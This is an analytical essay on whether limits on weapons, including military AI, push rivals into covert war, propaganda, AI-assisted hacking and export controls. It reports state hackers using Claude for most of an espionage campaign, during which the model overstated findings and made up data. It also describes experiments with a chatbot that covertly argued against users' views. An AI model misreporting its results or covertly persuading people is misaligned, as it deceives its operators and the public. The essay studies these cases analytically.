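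Irregular wars became less common just as the superpowers accepted much deeper cuts in their missiles. If tighter limits normally pushed rivals into sponsoring guerrillas, these wars should have become more common. But the rivalry was ending, which would have reduced both the missiles and the sponsorship.

### Elections and active measures

The United States and the Soviet Union were also interfering in foreign elections before the 1972 missile treaty. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union, or Russia after 1991, to help one side in a foreign election between 1946 and 2000. The United States made 81 of them and Moscow 36. One of the best known was the American campaign to keep the Communists from winning in Italy in 1948, before the Soviet Union had tested a nuclear bomb. Because these totals cover half a century, they can't show whether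 interference increased after 1972.

The clearest increase during détente was in Soviet "active measures", covert influence campaigns that included forged documents, planted newspaper stories and secretly funded front groups. According to Thomas Rid's history *Active Measures* (2020), American intelligence was especially aggressive in the early Cold War and later pulled back, while a new wave began in the late 1970s as the Soviet bloc's campaigns became better funded and more professional.

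| Activity | Before 1972 | After 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments with CIA backing | Rose from 10 in 1947 | Peaked at 33 in 1973, then fell |
| Governments with KGB backing | Fairly flat until the late 1960s, then rising | Reached 15 in 1980 |
| Covert American attempts at regime change | Most of the 64 attempts | The remainder |
| Civil wars under way | Rising since the late 1950s | Rising until the early 1990s |
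| Soviet active measures | Already widespread | Better funded and organised from the late 1970s |

The late-1970s wave of propaganda that Rid describes deserves more weight than the other trends, because Brezhnev explicitly expected propaganda to continue under détente. But its timing fits poorly with the redirection view, since SALT I was signed in 1972 and détente was breaking down by the late 1970s. Many of the new campaigns were also about weapons. Moscow covertly encouraged Western European opposition to the neutron bomb, an American weapon designed to kill with radiation, and then to new NATO missiles.

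Those campaigns complemented the arms race. A successful campaign could stop a Western missile for much less than it would cost to build a Soviet one to match it, but the campaigns had a target only because the Americans were still developing weapons that SALT did not cover. A broader limit could have removed that target and so reduced this kind of propaganda.

### Why secrecy appealed to both sides

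Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that governments often hide military involvement to keep a war limited, and that their rivals sometimes help them hide it. This explanation for covert conflict doesn't depend on treaties. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. Washington knew but kept quiet, because publicity would have created pressure at home to retaliate against the Soviet Union. Moscow kept its pilots away from places where the Americans might capture one. Each side could see that the other was trying to avoid a larger war.

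If Carson is right, fear of escalation pushed the superpowers into covert conflict two decades before SALT. This supports the broader idea that rivals look for safer ways to fight, but it weakens the case that SALT caused the covert conflicts of the 1970s.

Angola fits Carson's argument only in part. Kissinger's papers ruled out open military aid and proposed working through third parties, but they stressed the political risk that exposure would cause trouble with Congress and foreign governments. They also said Moscow might respond by increasing its own aid, which it could do more freely than the United States while keeping it secret. Kissinger worried about losing a contest of escalating aid, and the papers do not mention nuclear war.

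An agreement could still give governments another reason for secrecy. A government that wants to keep a treaty may hide an intervention it would once have announced. Covert operations would then become more common, but rivals would not necessarily be competing more, and an analyst who counted only covert operations would mistake the increase for greater rivalry.

### How Third World conflicts hurt SALT II

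Proxy wars also undermined détente. The war in Angola damaged détente so badly in American politics that Ford stopped using the word during the 1976 election campaign. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later wrote that SALT lay buried in the sands of the Ogaden.

Brzezinski's line overstates the case, because Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, which set equal ceilings on missiles and bombers, in June 1979, more than a year after the Ogaden war ended. The Senate hearings, published in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), continued into August. After a month of testimony, the treaty's prospects still looked fairly good, according to Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus*. Kissinger told senators that cooperation with Moscow had to come with a stronger American military. As with SALT I, some supporters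 of the limit also demanded more of the weapons it allowed.

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in January Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II. The Senate never approved the treaty, although both governments said they would respect its ceilings. Some historians think Soviet leaders were more willing to invade because they had little left to lose. The treaty was already struggling in Washington, and NATO had just decided to put new missiles in Europe. On this account, the prospect of a valuable agreement had restrained Moscow, as Kissinger had hoped, but this restraint weakened as the agreement became less likely.

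This makes simple comparisons over time unreliable. Suppose each limit encourages one extra proxy war, and each proxy war delays the next limit by five years. The years with the most proxy conflict would then have the fewest new limits, and an analyst might conclude that limits prevent proxy war. An analyst could just as easily make the opposite error. Leaders may seek limits because a rivalry has become frightening, and if the rivalry then continues, the limits will appear to have caused it.

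### How much rivalry could have moved

Détente provides almost no evidence of displacement by the United States. SALT I removed few launchers, the number of CIA-backed governments fell, and the papers on Angola cite Vietnam and local opportunities as causes. The Soviet case is less certain. Moscow gave up some launchers and became more active in Africa, but the Soviet records that might explain how its leaders connected the two are incomplete. The displacement ratio could be above zero, but decolonisation, Cuban ambition and American weakness after Vietnam probably explain most of the change.

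Even a low ratio could have done great harm, because a small amount of displaced spending can be very destructive if it goes to people who are already fighting. The American operation in Angola cost a tiny fraction of what a missile programme did, but the missiles were never fired, while Angola's civil war lasted until 2002 and killed hundreds of thousands of people. Outside aid was only one cause of that war.

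Brezhnev had signed arms limits while promising that the worldwide struggle would go on. Mikhail Gorbachev, by contrast, agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and over the next few years Moscow also reduced its support for allies in Africa and elsewhere. Soviet veterans of the Africa policy complained that he was abandoning old friends to please Washington. A failing economy gave the government reason to save money on both missiles and allies, and Gorbachev no longer thought the struggle was worth continuing.

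## How AI changes what hacking and propaganda can achieve

A Soviet influence campaign in the 1970s needed forgers, front groups and friendly journalists. A language model can now write the articles, hold the conversations and do much of a hacker's work. If AI has made hacking and propaganda far more effective, a limit on military AI may push more effort into them than the history of the naval treaties and détente suggests.

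Whether a limit pushes rivalry into hacking or propaganda depends on how effective they are compared with the weapon it restrains. In the earlier worked example, hacking became worth taking up once it was about 0.63 times as effective as the weapon. AI is improving weapons too, so without a limit this ratio may not change. But a limit could raise it by holding weapons back while hackers kept using every new model. Suppose hacking starts out half as effective as the weapon, and AI would double the effectiveness of both within five years. Without a limit, hacking would still be half as effective. With a limit that allowed the weapon only half of its improvement, hacking would end up 1/1.5, or about 0.67, times as effective, just above the threshold.

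### State hackers and their AI systems

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first detailed account of a government's hackers handing most of their work to AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how, in September 2025, a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

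Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operators for two to ten minutes.

If people do only a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was smaller because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the operators had to check its results. Hacking is still a more attractive investment as a result. But a hacking unit that needs far fewer people has less use for forty engineers from a cancelled weapons programme, which weakens the argument about freed staff.

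A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) noted that one was a suspected Russian espionage campaign, and that people now often oversaw the hacking rather than doing it themselves. CyberScoop reported that the Russian-aligned campaign targeted more than 20 organisations, and summarised Anthropic's report as finding that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. If so, governments with weak hacking units would gain more from AI than those with strong ones.

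Hackers don't need an American company's model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that researchers at Dream, a security company, had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

None of this measures how common AI hacking is. An AI company reports only the hackers it catches among its own users, so a longer list of cases may mean more hacking, more customers or better detection. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful, although admitting that Chinese spies had used one was bad publicity. The timing doesn't fit the redirection view either, because the Chinese campaign came 14 months before the Shenzhen understanding, and the hackers took up AI because it had become good enough.

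Under Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control, hackers who do more and do it faster are easier to discover. The 2025 campaign also fits this theory. Claude sent thousands of requests, at a pace no human team could match, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually led to the operation's discovery. But Anthropic, which noticed the activity, was also supplying the model, and a government running a model on its own computers would only have to hide from the victim.

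### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To break into a system, an attacker usually finds a flaw in some software, then writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. AI could be good at one of these steps and poor at the other.

Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence on the model. It combined about fifteen standard tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to thirteen months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also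 found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model tested had failed all ten.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded roughly 2.4 times as many serious flaws as the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times as many in May, but they were also searching much harder, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Epoch AI thinks older models might have found many of the same flaws if as much money had been spent on running them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw, and raised four false alarms, in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools.

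The number of known flaws is a poor guide to how much hacking will follow. If attackers exploit one in every hundred known flaws, and AI triples the number known without changing that rate, three times as many flaws will be used in attacks. A steady percentage would therefore mean that defenders were gaining no advantage over attackers. If defenders had found and fixed most of the additional flaws first, the percentage should fall.

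Progress has been quick whichever skill is measured. Lyptus Research, according to The Decoder, tested models on 291 hacking tasks and measured each task by the time a human expert would need. The length of task the best models could do doubled every 5.7 months from 2024, or more than fourfold a year, and reached about three hours by early 2026. One model managed tasks of ten and a half hours with a larger computing budget, so the three-hour figure probably understates what a well-funded government could do.

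### How fast other governments catch up

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot monitor or block its use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated the lag for slightly older models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

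Tests differ on how close Z.ai's models are to the best American ones. Axios reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat leading American models on CyberGym, a test built on known software flaws, but Epoch AI already considered that test too easy to separate the best models. CAISI, a US government testing centre, judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

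Half a year matters little for displacement, because ministries would take years to move from weapons to hacking, though it matters a great deal in a war or to a company rushing to fix its software. By the time a government had signed a limit, closed a weapons programme and retrained the staff, it could download a better hacking model than any that existed when the talks began. Governments that signed nothing could do the same, so if hacking grew in both groups at the same time, that would point to AI rather than the limit as the cause.

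### What defenders gain

How effective hacking is depends on defenders, who have the same models. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted the head of security at Cisco, which makes network equipment, as saying that Mythos could scan huge amounts of code quickly and help experienced staff reduce false alarms, freeing them to work on the most pressing risks. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said it had completed a year's worth of authorised test break-ins in under three weeks. Both companies were describing tools they had been given early access to, but the maintainers of curl, who were otherwise unimpressed, also praised the low number of false alarms.

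AI could hurt attackers by helping defenders find the security flaws that attacks rely on. Suppose a hacking unit holds ten flaws that nobody else knows about, and defenders have a 10 per cent chance of finding each one in any given year. After two years, about eight would still be usable. If AI raises the chance to 50 per cent, only two or three would be. A unit that wanted to keep a sabotage option ready for a crisis would have to keep replacing the flaws it lost, and would pay more to maintain the same threat.

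Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, though, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks, according to Tom Uren's newsletter on Lawfare.

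Defenders should therefore do best where software updates itself within hours, as it mostly does in browsers and phones. They will probably do worst in factories, power stations and older government networks, where an update may require stopping the machinery. These are also the targets that matter most to a government looking for a substitute for air strikes.

### AI against expert persuaders

AI's record is, if anything, more impressive in persuasion experiments than in hacking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with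 an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The researchers set up the debates to favour the human side. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Who did the persuading | Number of persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points |
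|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching against the AI | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | Several models | About 13 |

The AI's advantage was mostly volume. It sent about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI to human speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false, which would help a propagandist willing to lie.

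In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more on average, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years gave about 7 pence more. So the effect extends to what people do, as well as what they tell researchers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and also found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

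Most of the AI's persuasive effect fades within months. When Hackenburg's team followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An earlier British experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. This fading would matter little to a government trying to swing a vote next week, but one trying to turn a rival's public against an alliance would have to keep the conversations going.

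### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these participants had agreed to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could influence people while they used it for their own purposes. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

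The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, the equivalent of about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

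The most likely explanation is that people rarely talk to a chatbot about economic policy, so the covert version had few chances to influence them. It might do better on a subject that users raise every day, such as a war their country is fighting. If a government controlled a chatbot that most voters used, even a one-point shift could decide a close referendum. But few governments could gain that control in a rival's country.

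The experiment also differs from what propagandists usually do. Propagandists who use a false account in a messaging group hide who they are, but they can still argue openly. Their effect on a person who stays to argue might therefore be closer to 21 points than to 1, but few people will stay.

### Finding an audience

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Nearly all the experimental evidence concerns acceptance. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives a rough idea of reception. It described an American firm that had sent over three million campaign texts in the 2026 midterm elections, which led to about 35,000 conversations with voters, or a little over one per hundred texts.

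If every one of those conversations had the 21-point effect of an open conversation in the eight-week experiment, about 7,000 of the up to three million people contacted would have changed their answer. If the effect then faded as it did in Hackenburg's follow-up, about 1,000 would still hold the new view ten months later. Even these estimates are generous, since many of the texts only asked voters what they cared about. The firm was also working openly for candidates in its own country, while a foreign intelligence service would have to get past the platforms' checks as well.

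The foreign campaigns around those elections did poorly. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reported that American intelligence agencies had found attempts at meddling by Russia, Iran and others, but that the efforts appeared minimal overall. The research firm Graphika followed three groups of China-linked accounts on X and found that they got most of their attention from within their own circles. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian state-backed operation, used more than 50 fake accounts, 150,000 posts and 1,000 automated accounts to target American, Israeli and French elections simultaneously. Those figures measure its output, and nobody has published a figure for how many real people it convinced.

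An Iran-linked campaign published about 100 articles under invented names in the fifteen months to October 2026, mostly on relations with the United States. That is fewer than two a week, and AI could produce thousands a day, so the supply of text was not what limited the campaign. The articles came more often after war broke out between the two countries in February. In this case propaganda increased along with fighting, as one would expect if the two complement each other.

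Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asked why tools that every campaign and intelligence agency can buy had produced no visible effect, and concluded that their success in studies had not carried over to the real world. That is a fair reading of the evidence on large effects, but the evidence can't rule out small ones, because a campaign that moved a quarter of a per cent of voters couldn't be distinguished from the other causes of shifting votes. Some operations may also have escaped notice. Researchers who spoke to CNA thought the greater danger was a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results don't measure.

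Influence operations are evidently growing even without arms limits. American spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in 2026. The advertisers were mostly Republicans trying to beat Democrats, and no treaty had restricted their other options.

### Military jobs that either could take over

Armed forces want autonomous weapons to find targets, strike them quickly, overwhelm defences and hold off an attacker when communications fail. Hacking and propaganda can each do some of these jobs, or make some unnecessary, but they are useless for the rest.

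AI has helped hackers most clearly with spying. In the September 2025 campaign, hackers used it to steal information and sort it by intelligence value, work that would once have taken many analysts. Stolen plans are more likely to help somebody aim a drone than to replace it, because they don't show which road a tank is on now. For the reasons Rovner gave, governments would want those plans whether or not they had signed a limit, so most of the growth in AI espionage would have happened anyway.

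Delay and sabotage are closer substitutes for force. A government could hold up an enemy's mobilisation by scrambling railway schedules or port software, and it might prefer that to bombing the port. AI has made exploits cheaper and faster to write, which should shorten the months of preparation that made earlier sabotage a poor replacement for force. There is still little public evidence that it has done so. The campaign Anthropic documented most fully ended in theft, with no machinery broken, and tests on simulated networks leave out the engineers who can switch to manual control. Someone planning sabotage also needs to know what will break and for how long, so relying on a model that invents findings is dangerous. Hacking is probably now good enough that restricting a strike programme would shift some effort into it, mainly against fixed targets and in peacetime.

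Neither hacking nor propaganda can do much to seize or defend territory. A country that wants drones to sink landing ships needs a way to stop those ships. Malware might delay their departure, and propaganda might weaken public support in the invading country, but troops who are already ashore have to be fought. Hacking is nearly useless for this, even with a better language model.

Displacement is limited by how many of the weapons' jobs hacking can do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a limit removes 60 units of spending on autonomous weapons, 40 for fighting over territory and 20 for scouting and sabotage. If hacking replaced all the scouting and sabotage at equal cost but none of the fighting over territory, the displacement ratio would be a third. If it replaced only half the scouting and sabotage, the ratio would be a sixth. The ratio would be much higher only if a ministry had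 to spend the money on hacking regardless of which jobs hacking could do.

Existing limits might not remove even that much. They mostly require a person to be involved in major decisions, and the Chinese hackers did this without any rule requiring it. Human approval took minutes in an operation that ran for hours, a few per cent of the total time. A delay of minutes would be far too long in a missile attack on a ship. But a "major military operation" takes days or weeks to prepare, so requiring human approval slows an army very little and gives it little reason to turn to hacking instead.

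Propaganda suits only one military aim, political pressure. A government might try to persuade voters in a rival's ally to oppose sending weapons, as Moscow once campaigned against the neutron bomb. AI would let it argue with each voter in their own language. So far the bottleneck is finding voters who will listen, and money from a cancelled drone programme would do little to remove it. Such campaigns are also so cheap that a government could multiply its spending on them several times and still spend a small fraction of what a weapons programme costs, so displacement into propaganda should be close to zero as a share of spending. The political effect could be far out of proportion to the budget if the government already controlled a chatbot or social network that its rival's citizens used every day.

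## Export controls and sanctions as a field of rivalry

Governments usually have to announce economic coercion, because companies and customs officers can't follow a secret rule. It is therefore easier to date than hacking or propaganda, and to compare with the timing of military limits. If limits on weapons push rivalry into trade, trade pressure should rise after those limits. Trade pressure could also be part of a separate contest that began before the limits and affects who can build military AI.

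### How a supply chain becomes a weapon

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why trade gives some governments power over others. Networks of finance, data and production tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hubs that most others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut a rival off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

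The supply chain for AI chips has several chokepoints. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Nearly every stage relies on some American software or equipment. The US government therefore claims authority over chips made with American technology, even if they never enter the United States.

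China's strongest chokepoint is in rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, including those in drones and missiles. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Few of the other countries that mine rare earths can also refine them.

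Existing chokepoints took decades to form, so a government can't create one by reassigning engineers from a cancelled drone programme. If limits on military AI displaced rivalry into export controls and sanctions, governments would use existing chokepoints more aggressively, which requires some legal staff and very little money. As with propaganda, the displacement ratio measured in spending would be close to zero even if the damage were enormous. The dates of new restrictions and the motives behind them are therefore better evidence of displacement than budgets are.

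### Chip controls and countermeasures since 2022

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences to sell China advanced chips and the equipment to make them | |
| August 2023 | | Requires licences to export gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Restricts downgraded chips and extends controls to more than 40 countries | |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
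| April 2025 | Announces global tariffs and restricts Nvidia's H20 chip | Restricts seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries | Broadens its rare-earth controls, including outside China |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiaries rule for a year | Suspends the October controls and the mineral ban |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, for a quarter of the revenue | |
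| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to advanced chips | Extends its suspensions into January 2027 |

The American controls had a military purpose from early on. In 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, said it wanted to withhold chips needed for AI "used in military applications" (quoted in Mondaq, *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors*, 2023). The first controls came two years before Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons, so none of the five recent limits on military AI can have caused them.

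China's countermeasures mostly answered American trade measures. The mineral ban came within days of Biden's December 2024 chip controls, and the first rare-earth controls followed Trump's tariffs. The countermeasures also helped China win concessions. Hindustan Times' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia's Push to Export AI Chips to China* reported that Washington prepared concessions in exchange for rare-earth magnets before the October 2025 summit in Busan, South Korea. Trump still decided not to offer Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips after his advisers objected. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) described the deal that followed, in which each side suspended its newest controls for a year.

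The chip controls diverted a good deal of effort into workarounds. Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just under the 2022 threshold, and Chinese companies stockpiled it during the year Washington took to restrict it, according to Swanson and Tobin in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* Others smuggled chips or rented them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), partly because data centres there could sell computing time to Chinese customers. Renting a chip is almost as good as owning one, so the shift was easy, much as navies shifted from battleships to cruisers. This offers little guidance on whether a ban on autonomous weapons would lead to more sanctions, because sanctions can't substitute for drones.

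### The rule of 19 November 2026

The remote access rule restricts this renting. Anyone sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre gives companies based in China or certain other countries more computing power than about 758 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sellers must also find out who the data centre's customers are. Chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, except for some American companies.

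The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and reached their understanding on human involvement in military decisions. The drafting history shows that the rule was not a case of displacement, but it would look like one in a dataset of limits and trade measures, because Washington accepted a limit and tightened a trade measure on the same day.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on rented computing in October 2023. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped Biden's global chip licensing rule but planned to restrict countries that had diverted chips to China, Lai and Hawkins reported in *Trump to rescind global chip curbs, prep new AI restrictions*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to let BIS regulate remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the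 Senate did not pass the bill.

By late August the United States was drafting a rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* gave as one reason Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. A White House official had alleged that Moonshot trained it on Nvidia servers in Thailand. This was before Trump and Xi set up their AI dialogue in September, and well before Shenzhen.

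Officials can act in anticipation of a limit, so the order of events alone isn't conclusive. But the aim of closing the rental gap predates even the Lima statement, and the Shenzhen understanding isn't known to have cancelled any American programme that the rule could replace.

Diplomacy seems to have delayed the rule. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (July 2025) reported that officials were debating whether to abandon the replacement while they looked for leverage in trade talks. Bessent then pushed for action for months in 2026, but Trump's courtship of Xi slowed the effort, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Legal doubts may also have contributed to the delay, since BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access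 To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) noted.

The rule probably moved forward at last because of a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned, though only briefly, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Reports had also accused the Commerce Department of ignoring smuggling. The summit may have affected the exact date, since Trump often announces measures against Chinese technology before such meetings (The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026).

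A small amount of displacement is still possible. Bessent led the AI talks and also pushed for the rule. He may have wanted to show that he could negotiate with Beijing and still be tough, much as senators demanded new weapons programmes in return for supporting SALT I. If the talks brought the rule forward by a few weeks, that would count as displacement, but the wish for good relations had delayed the rule for months.

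China's foreign ministry called the rule "a typical example of economic coercion", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But five days after the summit, Beijing extended the suspension of its mineral export ban until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The next day Washington announced plans for tariffs on several trading partners, including 20 per cent on China. Its stated reason was excess factory capacity, which is unrelated to military AI.

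### Trade pressure in the Cold War

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a Paris-based committee that from 1950 listed goods its members should not sell to communist countries. The lists grew during the Korean War, and the members cut them heavily in 1954 and again in 1958. No treaty limited missiles at the time, so these early changes followed Cold War tension and the allies' wish to trade rather than arms limits.

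Trade then grew quickly under détente. American exports to the Soviet Union rose from about $160 million in 1971 to $3.6 billion in 1979, much of it grain. CoCom survived, but its members approved more exceptions.

The Jackson–Vanik amendment is the best candidate for a case where arms limits pushed rivalry into economic pressure. Senator Henry Jackson, who distrusted SALT I, proposed it in October 1972, about four months after Nixon signed the agreement. It became law in January 1975 and denied normal tariff rates and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet Union responded by rejecting the trade agreement it had signed with Nixon.

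In this case trade pressure did follow an arms limit, but two other events explain it better. In August 1972 the Soviet government imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, many of them Jewish. Nixon was also offering Moscow normal tariffs for the first time in two decades. Jackson's amendment required détente, because Congress can't deny a benefit that nobody is offering, but it didn't require the missile freeze. Total trade kept growing despite the amendment.

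The United States restricted trade with the Soviet Union most sharply when détente collapsed. In January 1980, Carter shelved SALT II and cancelled the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain to the Soviet Union. Washington also stopped requesting CoCom exceptions for Soviet buyers. American exports to the Soviet Union fell to about $1.5 billion that year. The United States was a large grain supplier but did not control the world's supply, so Moscow bought much of the missing grain from Argentina and other countries.

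President Ronald Reagan was an exception to this pattern, because he lifted the grain embargo in April 1981 while increasing military spending. The embargo had been costing American farmers money, and Reagan had promised them he would end it. Controls became tighter on technology, which had a weaker lobby and greater military value. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and both sides had agreed to large cuts in missiles.

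Trade pressure mostly rose and fell with military tension, which fits the idea that the two are complements. CoCom tied them together directly, since its controls were meant to keep Western technology out of Soviet weapons. The grain embargo is weaker evidence of a link, because the invasion of Afghanistan prompted both the embargo and the delay to SALT II, and one need not have affected the other. Either way, the record gives little evidence that limiting arms pushes rivals into economic warfare.

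The last two years look similar. Both governments imposed their harshest trade restrictions in 2025, when they were making no agreements on military AI, and suspended many of them before the AI talks of 2026. The tightest chip controls stayed in place throughout, as CoCom's controls did during détente.

### What the controls cost Chinese laboratories

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship model could slip to mid-2027. If each Moonshot release is three months behind the best American model and the company publishes nothing between releases, its average lag would rise from six months with a six-month gap to nine months with a one-year gap.

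Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* also puts the figure at nine months for Chinese models in general, up from three to six in September. But that estimate is partly based on a second obstacle. American companies have become better at preventing distillation, the training of a model on a more capable model's answers. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Z.ai's next flagship was already late, partly for this reason, when the chip rule took effect, so the rule doesn't explain the whole delay.

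These are forecasts about a rule that is two weeks old, and companies hurt by a rule have some reason to call the damage severe. People have disagreed about the earlier controls for years. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that rivalled American ones and needed far fewer chips, many concluded that the controls had failed. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, told Swanson and Tobin that Washington had been too slow, and that an earlier ban on the H800 would have made DeepSeek's work harder. Both views could be partly right, since a laboratory that is short of chips works more slowly but also learns to use them more efficiently.

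Later that year, the shortage was hurting companies more in serving customers than in training models, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Moonshot admitted that its popular new model was very slow.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the curbs would probably widen the gap between Chinese and American models at first, but that the shift to domestic chips could leave China less vulnerable later. Paul Triolo, a consultant, called 2027 critical for showing whether systems built on Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs.

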